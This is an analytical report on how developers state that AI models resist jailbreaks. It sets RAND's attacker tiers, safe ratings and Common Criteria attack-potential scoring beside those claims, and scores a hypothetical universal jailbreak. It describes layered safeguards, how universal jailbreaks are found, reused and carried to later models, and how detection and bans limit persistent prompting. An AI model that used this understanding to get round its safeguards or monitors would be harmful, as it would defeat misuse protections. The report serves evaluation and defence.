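# Attacker tiers from security engineering and claims that AI models resist jailbreaks

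## What a jailbreak robustness claim says and omits

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the blocked help ranges from abusive messages to instructions for making a weapon. Developers expect people to try, so they often make public statements, called robustness claims, about how well a model resists. In a complete claim, the developer states that a given system's safeguards hold against stated attackers for a stated purpose, but most claims are less complete. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published when the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a comparison of four leading models, noted that labs had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, mostly by comparing a model with the version before it.

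Security engineers already sort attackers into tiers by resources, skill, time and access, and then say which tier a system should withstand. RAND, an American research institute, has five such tiers for operations that try to steal the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it up. If a developer making a jailbreak claim also described the attacker by resources, skill and persistence (how long and how often the attacker keeps trying after failures, refusals or account bans), would the claim be precise enough for somebody to prove it wrong?

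### What stands between a misuser and an answer

Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to keep misusers from getting harmful help. On a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's or a partner's servers, a harmful request can meet several safeguards in turn. A classifier, a second model trained to spot dangerous content, checks the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse it, because the developer trained it to. If the model answers anyway, a classifier also checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. Afterward, slower and more powerful classifiers search the records for signs of a jailbreak.

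Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described roughly this arrangement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic added some slower measures: manual vetting of the few customers who may use the model without the real-time classifiers, rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting serious jailbreaks, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and a plan for repairing weaknesses, often within one to ten days. Such layering is called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) said developers were adopting it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among OpenAI's layers.

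When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these layers are not included. Anyone can then download the model and run it with no classifier in front of it and nobody reading the records.

A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters more than a prompt that gets one answer because serious misuse tends to take many answers. Anthropic expected that people without expert training who wanted to build a CBRN weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Someone who needs forty answers and has to find a new jailbreak for each one must search forty times, leaving refusals in the records each time. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and the finder can share it with others. It may also work on later models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model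 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

This reasoning depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If one or two good answers are enough to cause the harm, a prompt that happens to get them is dangerous, and Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker against such threats. The word "universal" also has no fixed threshold. FAR.AI applies it to a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic uses "highly effective universal jailbreaks" for methods that extract detailed and accurate information for a majority of questions. A method that gets full answers to 60% of questions would meet Anthropic's threshold but not FAR.AI's.

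### One success rate, two situations

Red-teaming is the authorised attempt to break safeguards in order to measure or improve them. It most often produces an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets usable help. The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the rate usually counts goals, not attempts, so if a tester puts the same request to a model fifty times and gets an answer once, that request may count as a success.

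Very different tests can produce the same attack success rate. Suppose two developers each report a rate of 10%. The first recruited casual users, gave each of them one harmful request, and let them try ten prompts. The second hired experts and gave each of them one harmful request and a month to work on it, enough for about 1,600 prompts at ten per working hour. In both tests, one participant in ten got an answer.

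If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 10% chance of at least one success then implies that the first system fails on about one prompt in 95 and the second on about one in 15,000. If the testers were swapped, an expert with a month would almost certainly break the first system, and a casual user with ten prompts would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of breaking the second.

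| | Casual user, 10 prompts | Paid expert, 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Second system | about 0.07% | 10% |

Both developers can truthfully publish the same 10%.

The formula is a simplification that can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's success. Experts learn from their failures, so their later prompts should work better than their early ones. But an average can hide requests that never succeed. A rate of 1% per attempt might mean that each of a hundred requests succeeds one time in a hundred, in which case repeated attempts help the attacker, or that one request always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do, in which case repeating them gains nothing. Account bans can also stop the attempts before the month is over.

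In real results, too, the choice of what to count can make the same models seem more or less safe. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public red-teaming contest in November 2026, in which participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke a model on 2.8% of attempts, or 157,308 times. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179, about a quarter, managed at least one break.

### What "robust to jailbreaks" leaves open

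The length of the attempt is one of at least six things that the bare phrase does not settle.

- Which system? The same model may sit behind several classifiers in one product and none in another. For the safety ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testers reached closed models through the developers' own services but ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. That is a fair picture of what a misuser would meet, though it means that a score belongs to a whole service in one case and to a bare model in the other. Versions differ too. Anthropic warned that some of its red-teaming evidence came from earlier classifiers and that the ones it deployed might be less robust. Between developers the gap is far larger: FAR.AI found a more than hundredfold spread in the price of breaking its four models.

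- Which harm? Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Some test requests are hardly harmful in the first place. In one published set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

- What counts as success? Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks in two ways. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's responses to these attacks, they found that 31 of 50 had merely restated the request. A stricter test again would ask about uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools.

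- Who attacks? FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, real expertise in jailbreaking multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Skill in the harmful activity itself is a separate matter, since a trained chemist can use a partial answer that would be worthless to a beginner.

- With what? Money and software count here, and so does access. Researchers commonly grade access from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, down to no-box, where the attacker has no direct access at all. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort as a further thing to state.

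- For how long? Ten prompts and a month of work are both "testing".

A claim that specifies none of the six is hard to dispute because it leaves unclear what would refute it. Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems use the term threat model for a statement of the conditions under which a defence should hold, including the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. "Robust to jailbreaks" can be either, depending on how it is read. On a strict reading, one success by anybody refutes it, and every current model fails. If it is read loosely, the developer can answer any success by saying that the attacker was unusually skilled, the harm was minor, or the product was a different one.

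Anthropic's 2025 report explains how the company interpreted its policy's requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic acknowledged that there were several reasonable ways to read this. It took the standard to mean finding the likeliest paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and putting significant obstacles in those paths, rather than making safeguards 100% effective. This makes the harm clear and partly defines the attackers, who are individuals or groups with a basic scientific or technical background and a need for sustained help. How large an obstacle must be to count as significant remains a matter of judgement. Anthropic said that a quantitative target was difficult to identify because nobody can yet put a well-grounded number on the underlying risk. The same policy called for red-teaming against attackers with "realistic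 access levels and resources", but the published report doesn't say what budget or level of skill is realistic. An outsider could therefore find a jailbreak that took a skilled person three weeks and not know whether it counted against the claim.

### Safes rated by minutes and tools

Safe makers face a similar difficulty, since a burglar with enough time and equipment will get into any safe. They therefore rate each safe against a burglar with specified tools and time. The security writer Schneier (2001) explained in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* that a "TL-15" rating means the safe is secure against someone limited to safecracking tools and 15 minutes' working time. The testing organisation UL determines the rating by having skilled safecrackers attack real safes. Its scale (UL, 2009) goes up to TXTL-60X6, for safes whose body and door both resist tools, torches and explosives.

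The rules for gun safes show how specific a claim of resistance can be. UL Solutions describes three attack levels. The first involves one technician with common hand tools and five minutes, and the second involves two technicians with more aggressive tools, including carbide drills. According to wording reproduced by Intertek, another testing company, a container at the second level must resist, for ten minutes of net working time with listed tools, any attempt to open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. It must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with the means to anchor it. These rules specify nearly every item on the list above: the object, the attackers, the equipment, the time, and a measurable definition of failure. A buyer may think ten minutes is too short, but buyer and maker agree on what the maker has promised, and a hole of that size after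 nine minutes would show that the safe doesn't meet it.

A jailbreak claim needs a criterion that is linked to harm as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which anyone could test but which has nothing to do with safety. The six-square-inch hole is a good criterion because someone can reach through it and take what is inside. A criterion with a comparable link to harm is harder to find for jailbreaks.

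The ratings also may not carry over at all. Schneier raised the parallel in order to reject it for computer networks. He argued that safecracking tools change slowly while new attacks on software appear all the time, so a rating might be obsolete within months or weeks. Once someone has discovered a sophisticated attack, others can copy it with effectively no effort. He asked what would happen to a server with a perfect rating on the day someone published a way in. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of failed defences for machine-learning models, makes the related point that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

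The minutes a safe can withstand an attack matter for two reasons. A guard may arrive before the burglar finishes, and the burglar has to spend the same time again on the next safe. A hosted model has a rough equivalent of the guard, because the developer can notice a long run of suspicious prompts and close the account. But once a universal jailbreak is public, attackers no longer have to repeat the work. The first person to find the method may have needed a month and expertise, but others can copy it without either until the developer fixes the weakness.

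## Scales that rank attackers by resources

A safe rating specifies the burglar's tools and working time. RAND (2024) used more factors to define five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, for thieves of AI model weights. The factors are how many people take part, how skilled they are, how long they work, how much they can spend, and what infrastructure and access they have before they start.

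### RAND's five tiers

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure at the start | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
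| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outsiders. Insiders have significant access but far less money and expertise |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in several professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not stated separately |
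| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, in a similar mix of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure developed over decades, plus the same state resources | Access developed over decades |

RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. The budget grows unevenly between them, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one in the table, so the figures are approximate upper limits. Three professionals with $200,000 and two months exceed the limits of OC2, so they would count as OC3 despite having only a fifth of that tier's maximum budget.

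RAND ranks operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks at random or gives the target low priority, and in OC3 when it commits a full team for months. An intelligence agency's ordinary operations fall in OC4, and only the few that matter most to the most capable states fall in OC5. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. This is plausible for the United States at least, since RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. At the full budget, a hundred OC4 operations would cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation.

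This is why RAND treats each tier's title only as an example of who might belong there, and states that the definition takes precedence. If a company said it could withstand "cybercrime syndicates", a critic could ask which syndicates and how hard they were trying. The definition of OC3 largely settles both questions by specifying ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, regardless of who employs them.

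RAND also stipulated that each tier includes all the capabilities of the tiers below it. A system that withstands OC3 therefore withstands OC2 and OC1, and a developer can name one tier without listing the others. Real attackers don't fit this ordering as neatly, since a disgruntled researcher with a building pass has access that a well-funded foreign gang lacks. Under RAND's rule, an OC4 attacker has both the money and the insider's access, which seems reasonable for an intelligence agency that can bribe employees or plant its own.

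### From attackers to security levels

RAND needed the tiers to work out which defences an AI company should have against which attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at companies that build the most capable AI models, eight of them in senior security posts. The others were six government specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

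With their help, and from published sources, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from cracking passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, if a majority of the commenting experts thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

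The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND defined the question closely:

- The score is for a single operation.
- The target is an average technology company with only the security measures that nearly everyone has. If the attack is a way of overcoming one particular defence, the target has that defence too.
- Success means real progress toward the weights, even if the attacker would need further steps to take them.
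- The attacker must be willing to accept the cost and risk, as well as able to carry out the attack.

The resulting scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and many gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore used what it called a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, disregarding any that the record of real attacks contradicted.

Because each score is for a single operation, a company can't use it to estimate how likely it is to suffer a theft. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, as it does with repeated prompts. A tier describes how strong an attacker is, but not how many such attackers there are. The number of attackers matters more for a public chatbot, which anyone can try to misuse, than for stored model weights, which only a few groups will ever attack.

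RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the tiers and defined each by the attackers it should stop. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. RAND used the feasibility scores to draft a list of measures for each level. It assumed that attackers could use a vector if it scored above 1 for them, and it placed defences against that vector in the lowest level whose matching attackers could use it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and its own staff can leave out the defences specific to those vectors. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion with the experts.

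Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND is less confident about the higher levels, saying that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

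RAND bases its levels on expert judgement of what a list of measures would withstand, whereas UL bases its safe ratings on test attacks. RAND offers the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard. A company that has adopted every SL3 measure has good reason to think it could stop an OC3 operation, but it has not shown this by experiment.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five attacker tiers to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. The researchers consulted 20 experts in a workshop and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. They drew up a separate set of security levels because an employee can give away an idea in conversation, whereas model weights fill terabytes. The experts rated several attacks, including the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for OC1 because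 such attacks succeed through the defender's mistakes. The researchers noted that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2. A tier therefore applies to a particular asset, and a company that named one tier for its "security" in general would not be specifying which asset it meant.

### Three other scales

Other fields have ranked attackers for other purposes, and the purpose largely determines what each scale measures.

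#### The Defense Science Board's tiers

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board advised the US Secretary of Defense on how to keep military systems working under cyberattack. The board ranked attackers in six tiers, mainly by what they can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let them into a system.

- Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit vulnerabilities that are already known. Those in Tier I use other people's tools, and those in Tier II can write their own.
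- Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new vulnerabilities. Tier IV consists of larger, well-organised teams, either criminal or state.
- Attackers in Tiers V and VI create vulnerabilities in systems that are otherwise well protected. A Tier V state tampers with products during design, manufacture or delivery. A Tier VI state adds spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

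As an example from the top of the scale, the board described how Soviet agents modified 16 IBM typewriters in US diplomatic buildings between 1976 and 1984 to transmit nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The United States learned of this only through a tip from an allied intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the modification.

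The board used its tiers to decide where defence was worth paying for. It concluded that well-executed defences could handle Tiers I and II. The military would also need ways to limit the damage from successful attacks by Tiers III and IV. No defence would fully stop Tiers V and VI, so the country had to rely partly on deterrence. Because the country could not afford to protect every system against the top tiers, the board recommended isolating and protecting a small part of the force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds.

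Two of its observations make it harder to infer an attacker's tier from an attack. Powerful attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to avoid exposing their best techniques, and states sometimes lend advanced capabilities to less capable groups. A crude attack may therefore come from a very capable attacker, and a system that has repelled one attempt by an intelligence agency may not have faced the agency's best attack.

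#### IBM's attacker classes

IBM's scale, from a 1991 article about the design of its products, is for hardware, such as processors that store cryptographic keys, that has to keep secrets from people who can handle it. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes its three classes. Class I, "clever outsiders", are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training, potential access to most of the system, and often excellent instruments. Class III, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and recruit Class II attackers.

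The classes help a designer choose how much physical protection to build into a device. They include no figures for time or money. Anderson and Kuhn's examples show how easily an attacker can move from one class to another. The researchers exposed a working smartcard chip with tools that cost $30 at a pharmacy. Class I attackers sometimes used professional laboratories through student projects, and low-budget attackers could rent time on machines worth several million dollars.

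Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether the attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks commonly used one security module whose protection a visiting service engineer could have disabled on one visit, then extracted the keys on the next. The banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. The same device would need much stronger protection in the attacker's own workshop, even if the attacker's skills and budget were no greater.

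#### The IEC 62443 security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* summarises the lower levels. SL 0 has no requirements. SL 1 is protection against casual or coincidental violations. SL 2 is protection against intentional violations by attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 is protection against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, associates SL 4 with nation-states and other groups that have high resources. These levels are unrelated to RAND's, which use the same abbreviation, so anyone who writes "SL3" in a claim has to specify which scale they mean.

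Engineers using the IEC levels divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. According to the IEC, the international body behind the standard, they then assess the risks to each zone and conduit and assign it a target level. The standard separately defines capability levels, which describe what a control system can provide. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide from a supplier of industrial controllers, explains that the level of a zone or conduit determines which components the engineers must select for it. Jailbreak claims would be clearer if they also separated targets from capabilities, because a reader can easily confuse "we designed the safeguards to stop this attacker", which is a target, with "the safeguards stop this attacker", which is a capability.

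The IEC levels also take motivation into account. RAND's table of resources does not do so directly, but RAND covers motivation through the attacker's willingness to proceed and the distinction between a state's standard and top-priority operations. The IEC levels give no numbers, so two engineers could disagree about whether $50,000 counts as "low" or "moderate" resources, and the names of typical attackers don't help much. *IEC 62443 Standard*, a documentation page from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, lists cybercrime under SL 2, with the resources of an isolated individual, while the teaching notes put organised crime under SL 3. The notes put disgruntled employees under SL 2, with beginners who use other people's tools, but RAND puts them in OC3 with crime syndicates. Each placement is defensible, since a "criminal" may be one person or an organisation and an "employee" may or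 may not have access to anything important. These differences support RAND's rule that the definition overrides the title.

### Weaknesses in RAND's tiers

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure, and that a single scale simplifies this. The clearest example is OC3, which includes both a ten-person criminal team from outside and a single employee on the inside. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The defensive measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 list includes those for both.

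RAND scored each attack vector according to whichever attacker in the tier was best at it, so the OC3 scores describe a composite with the syndicate's skills and the employee's access. This is a sensible way to plan a defence, but it makes the tier awkward to test, because no single red team of ten outsiders would represent that composite. A company that withstood such a team could say it had withstood the external half of OC3. To claim the whole tier, it would also have to test its defences against someone with an employee's access.

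The experts also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed in principle about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. More interviews might not have settled this, because the evidence is mostly secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore better supported at lower tiers such as OC2, where a company can draw on a long record of known attacks, than at OC5, where its claims depend heavily on which experts it asked.

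The third weakness is the use of money as a measure. People often estimate an attack's difficulty by its price. RAND's example is a claim that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through a flaw in the Chrome browser. That is most of the attack's total cost, which includes developing and using the capability. The marginal cost is the cost of one more operation once the attacker has the capability. Suppose that each use takes $5,000 of staff time. An attacker who starts with nothing pays $505,000 for the first operation, while an agency that already owns the exploit pays $5,000 for the next. Over fifty operations, the agency spends $750,000 including the exploit, or $15,000 per operation.

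An attack with a $500,000 price is cheap for some attackers, though a defender who looks only at the price would conclude that it is far too expensive for most purposes. RAND's warning is mainly about states, which routinely develop such tools and reuse them many times. The marginal cost is still seldom zero, because every use risks revealing the flaw to someone who will repair it.

RAND's definitions partly allow for this. The budget in each tier is for "the specific operation", and infrastructure the attackers already have is a separate item. An OC3 team with a $1 million budget may therefore use tools that would cost much more to build from scratch. The difficulty returns when someone reduces a tier to a single dollar figure, as in "it would take $1 million to break this system".

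### Why RAND kept a single scale

Given these problems, a company might prefer to describe its likely attackers in its own way. RAND notes that security frameworks for ordinary digital systems, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have shifted from predefined levels toward letting each organisation set its own requirements. A hospital and a bank face different threats, and if they used a single list of levels, they might focus on the wrong ones.

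RAND accepts that this is reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, when an organisation is mainly protecting its own economic interests. It becomes a problem when others would bear much of the harm. Without a common reference, companies can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and one security team's unusual view may affect people far outside the company. Policymakers have trouble judging whether a company's precautions are adequate, because each company describes them differently.

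AI developers also had a more immediate use for the scale, because several had published policies that promised stronger security as their models became more dangerous. Keeping such promises requires ranking attackers from weaker to stronger. RAND found that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it designed its levels to fit the policies.

The argument partly applies to jailbreaks. Outsiders would bear the harm from them too, and developers have also described their safeguards in their own terms. But RAND's tiers can't simply serve as jailbreak tiers, because RAND excluded the misuse of legitimate access to a model from its scope.

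RAND also leaves others to decide which security level, such as SL3 or SL4, a particular model needs. Its levels only match security measures to the attackers they would probably stop. Two people can therefore agree that a system would stop OC3 attackers and still disagree about whether that is enough. RAND expects readers whose case doesn't match a tier exactly to choose the closest one and adjust their defences. For example, a company worried about a five-person gang with an accomplice on its staff could start from OC3 and state the two differences, which would give a regulator more information than the phrase "sophisticated attackers".

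## Scales that rate the effort of an attack

RAND's tiers describe an attacker before any attack has happened. Product evaluators often start instead by looking for an attack that succeeds, then score the effort it needed and compare that score with the developer's claim. The Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories test products such as smart cards and operating systems, has an established method for doing this. The score is called the attack potential.

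### Points for time, skill and access

Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
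| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access (or none needed) 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, no window: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time needed to notice a possible weakness, develop a method and carry it out. A proficient attacker knows how that type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. The eight points for multiple experts apply only when separate steps need experts in quite different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. Five proficient people working together still score three. In the ratings for knowledge of the target, "restricted" means information that a developer shares with partners under a confidentiality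 agreement, and "critical" means information that only a few individuals know.

The window of opportunity combines the length of access, the number of copies of the product the attacker needs, and the risk of detection. Access for less than a day with fewer than ten copies is rated easy. Less than a month with fewer than a hundred copies is moderate, and anything beyond that is difficult. If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, there is no window and the attack fails, however skilled the attacker is.

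The table has no rows for budget or number of people, two of RAND's main measures. Money counts only through what it buys, such as equipment or an expert's time. Attackers can often trade one factor for another, so the evaluator looks for the lowest total. If an expert could carry out an attack in a day (6 points) and a proficient person could do it in a month (7 points), the attack scores 6.

The methodology defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but it assigns no points for motivation either. Except at the extremes, an attacker's motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack, and the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they decide which attackers the product should resist.

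### How a product passes or fails

The total places an attack in one of five bands. A product resists only attackers below the band of the easiest attack that works.

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None on the scale |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
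| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The developer chooses a level in advance. The evaluator then lists possible attacks, scores them on paper, and tries them out where the analysis leaves doubt. A single successful attack within the claimed level fails the product. For example, a product claimed to resist High attackers fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds, but it would have passed if the developer had claimed only Moderate.

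A worked example in the methodology shows how weak a reasonable-looking defence can be. Users of a terminal choose a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make five guesses every five minutes. That is 60 an hour, and on average the attacker finds the code after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. The attack scores one point for taking more than a day and nothing for the other factors, because it requires no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals. (The methodology's text places this score below Basic, although its table starts Basic at zero. The product fails either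 way.)

A product can pass even if the evaluator finds a weakness, as long as only a stronger attacker could exploit it. Such a weakness is called a "residual vulnerability" and doesn't have to be fixed. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, evaluators need to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up. A product certified against Basic attackers may therefore have a known 11-point attack, which the evaluator reports, and a 16-point attack that the evaluator never looked for. Such a certification is a weaker claim than "robust to jailbreaks", and a critic can refute it by demonstrating an attack worth nine points or fewer.

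Developers can use the same table to turn a description of attackers into a level. Suppose a company worries about a proficient partner with restricted information and a month to spend (3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points), and about an outside expert with two months and specialised equipment (6 + 7 + 4 = 17). The higher score is in the Moderate band, so the company should claim resistance to at least Moderate attackers.

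The points in the Common Criteria table are conventions. Evaluators may choose values between those listed, and the methodology states that the numbers are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. It also warns that weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. The table has no row for luck, though an evaluator can cite an attack's dependence on luck as a reason for a different rating.

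### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators of smart cards use a separate table, partly because the state of the art moves extremely quickly and powerful attacks are not necessarily costly, according to slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory. Another reason is that organisations that rely on certified cards need to know how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack once, and how much it takes to carry it out after somebody has published a script on the internet. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) therefore requires evaluators to score the two phases separately, as "identification" and "exploitation". ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft for the European Union's certification scheme, keeps this rule.

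In plainer words, the phases are discovery and repetition. The evaluator assumes that the discoverer writes step-by-step instructions and that a different attacker follows them on another card. ENISA describes this as the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they find. These are the points for three of the factors:

| Factor | Discovery | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour / a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
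| Layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |

A few days' work earns two points if only the discoverer has to do it, and four if every later attacker does. The higher score makes sense because slow repetition limits how many cards an attacker can break. If the discoverer extracts a master key that every card shares, repetition earns no points, since the instructions already contain the key. A universal jailbreak is similar because the finder can pass on the whole result as text.

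Finally, the evaluator adds the two scores. A total below 16 gets no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The total doesn't show how the points were split between discovery and repetition. A total of 18 could be 16 points for discovery and 2 for repetition, or 8 and 10. The difference matters to a bank that has issued a million cards, because an attack with a lower repetition score is easier to repeat on other cards.

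A card's score can also fall without any change to the card. If the discoverer had to invent a new type of attack, the development work adds points to the score only until a date the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as already available to attackers.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) extended the split from hardware to software products that people use to log in, on the grounds that creating an attack for the first time generally takes most of the skill and resources. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks similarly distinguishes between how easily attackers can obtain a technique and how much effort they then need to use it.

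### Scoring a universal jailbreak

The following scores are this report's own illustration, not an official evaluation. In this example, a skilled person finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted chatbot in about 50 hours, a figure like those from tests with human red-teamers. The person uses public knowledge and an ordinary laptop, so two of the five Common Criteria factors score zero, while scoring the other three requires judgement.

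- Elapsed time: somebody who fits the 50 hours into one week scores 1. In eight-hour days with the weekend off, the work takes a little over a week and scores 2. At two hours an evening it takes 25 days and scores 4.
- Expertise: a "skilled person" could be proficient (3) or expert (6). The question is whether the person adapted known methods or invented a new one.
- Window of opportunity: if the developer doesn't detect or ban anyone, access is unlimited (0). If detection is a real risk, 50 hours of prompting is moderate (4). If accounts count as copies of the product and the attacker gets through a hundred of them, access is difficult (10).

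| | Unlimited access | Moderate access | Difficult access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 4–7: Basic | 8–11: Basic or Enhanced-Basic | 14–17: Moderate |
| Expert | 7–10: Basic or Enhanced-Basic | 11–14: Enhanced-Basic or Moderate | 17–20: Moderate or High |

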